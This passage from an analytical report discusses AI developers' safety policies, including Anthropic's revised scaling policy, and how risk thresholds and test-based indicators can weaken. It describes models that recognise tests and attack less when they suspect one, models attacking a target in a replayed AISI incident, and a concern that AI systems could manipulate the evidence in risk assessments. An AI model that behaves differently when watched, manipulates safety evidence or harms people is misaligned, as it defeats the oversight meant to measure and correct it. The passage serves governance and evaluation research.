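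Some revisions have made policies stricter. Google DeepMind's April 2026 update added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, and recommended stronger protection against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies revise their policies without logging and justifying the changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment.

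### Anthropic's decision to stop promising a pause

The most disputed revision was to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The previous version allowed the company to release a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place, whatever competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the standard it recommends for the industry if other developers don't.

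Anthropic argued that society's risk depends on all developers together. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

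Anthropic replaced its old promise with two conditional ones. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its rivals with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one company is careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Both also require good information about competitors' unreleased models, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack.

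Critics see the change as part of the race it describes. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. Stelling and colleagues had earlier objected more generally to policies that measure risk relative to competitors. If every company may relax its standards when another does, all of them can end up with weaker standards without any of them choosing that result.

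The disagreement is about what one company's pause would achieve. If rivals would take its place, Anthropic is right that stopping alone might reduce safety. But a firm promise to stop might make it easier for others to stop, or for a government to require a pause. A company that expects to continue under pressure gives up that influence in advance. No developer has tested either claim by stopping for long while its rivals continued.

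The rewrite strengthened some obligations. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, share an unredacted version with at least 200 employees, and explain its reasoning if it relies on the argument that competitors pose similar risks. The company can still choose to pause, and in November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks before training the next model, to improve security and alignment. This shows that a company can slow down without a binding threshold, but the company alone decides when and for how long.

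Anthropic has changed even its remaining numerical threshold. In February, the threshold for automated research referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. By July, the policy had replaced the 2018–2024 pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it had observed for an extended period without such help. The July version also clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed it by as much. For example, if AI doubled the pace of research while a shortage of chips halved it, overall progress would be unchanged and the model would not cross the threshold.

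Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady overall pace does not suggest. But if a shortage is keeping the pace steady by offsetting AI's contribution, that shortage could end quickly. Progress would then double without any change in the AI, and this indicator would have given the company no warning. Reporting a measure of AI's own contribution alongside the overall pace would cover that case.

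### How an indicator stops measuring what it was chosen for

A fixed threshold can also become looser without any change in its wording if the indicator no longer measures the same thing. The simplest way this happens is that a developer trains its model towards the test. Suppose a model answers 40 of 200 restricted questions, or 20%. After its developer trains it to refuse questions of that kind, it answers 8, or 4%, which would meet a limit of 1 in 20. If other specialists then wrote 200 new questions and the model answered 30 of them, its real rate would be closer to 15%. This can happen without any cheating, because the effect of the training may only partly carry over to new questions.

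The remedy is to keep some test questions secret from the people who train the model and replace them regularly. This takes more work with a published test such as MASK, because any developer can train a model on similar cases. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the quality of the questions.

Saturation causes a different problem for thresholds than for trends. Developers often argue that a model is not dangerous because it fails a test that a dangerous model could pass. Once models pass nearly every test, developers can no longer make this argument, but the high scores don't prove that a model is dangerous either. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage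 risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI likewise treated doubt as a reason for more precaution when it said that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra.

The hardest problem is that some models recognise tests, so the measured rate can improve while behaviour in real use stays the same. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI replayed the July scenario with several Claude models. Newer models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

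The second fact makes the first hard to interpret. Suppose an old model and a new one both attack in 10% of the runs they think are real and 2% of the runs they suspect are tests.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it suspects a test | 20% | 80% |
| Attacks when it thinks the situation is real | 10% | 10% |
| Attacks when it suspects a test | 2% | 2% |
| Measured rate of attacks | 8.4% | 3.6% |

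The measured rate falls by more than half, even though the two models behave equally well when they hold the same belief about whether they are being tested. A regulator with a target of a 50% cut would record a success, but the two models might attack equally often in ordinary use, where they have less reason to suspect a test.

AISI's finding doesn't show that this happened. The newer models may really be safer, and suspicion can also raise the rate if a model thinks its actions have no real consequences. When AISI told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall. Either the model did not believe this, or it was not attacking mainly because it thought the target was fake. Evaluators can report the rate separately for runs with and without stated suspicion, but a model may suspect a test without saying so. A threshold on this indicator therefore needs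 a second source, such as checks on logs from real use.

In its policy, Anthropic anticipates an even worse version of the problem, in which AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The company therefore calls for very high standards of proof at that stage.

### The case for and against numerical limits

Developers argue that reliable estimates do not yet exist. Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It found that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing. A numerical target set too early could also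 direct effort towards the wrong thing, as xAI's limit on dishonest answers might.

Critics reply that vague terms let the limit move without anyone noticing. Stelling and colleagues argue that a stated tolerance would let outsiders examine how much risk a company accepts and notice if it later accepts more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) similarly argues for defining an unacceptable level of risk, because this forces people to decide how much they will accept.

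The developers' objection is strong against a precise limit on capability scores, since nobody can yet say how much harm a given score implies. It is much weaker against publishing a tolerance, which depends mainly on values, or against limiting things companies can already measure. Anthropic found the sixfold buffer too precise for the available science, but it set a maximum of six months between risk reports. It could similarly set a provisional limit on how long its staff take to contain an agent.

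Critics have to accept that a published number may be wrong and that the company will then need to change it. An explicit number makes the change easy to see, as it did when Anthropic dropped the buffer, but only an outside body can reject the change. Under most current arrangements, the company that sets a limit can also change it.
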